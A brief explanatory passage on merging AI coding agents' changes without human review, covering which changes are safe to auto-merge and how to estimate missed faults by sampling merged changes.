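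Review agents miss faults, and Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed relatively more changes later in projects that merged more without review. The safest changes to merge without human review are those that an automatic check can confirm and a revert can fully undo, such as a corrected link in the documentation. A revert cannot fully undo a change to stored invoice dates, because it restores the code but not the data.

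A team can estimate how many serious faults it misses by having people review a random sample of the changes it merged automatically. If they find serious faults in 3 of 100 changes, the best estimate is that 60 of every 2,000 such changes are faulty. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 170.
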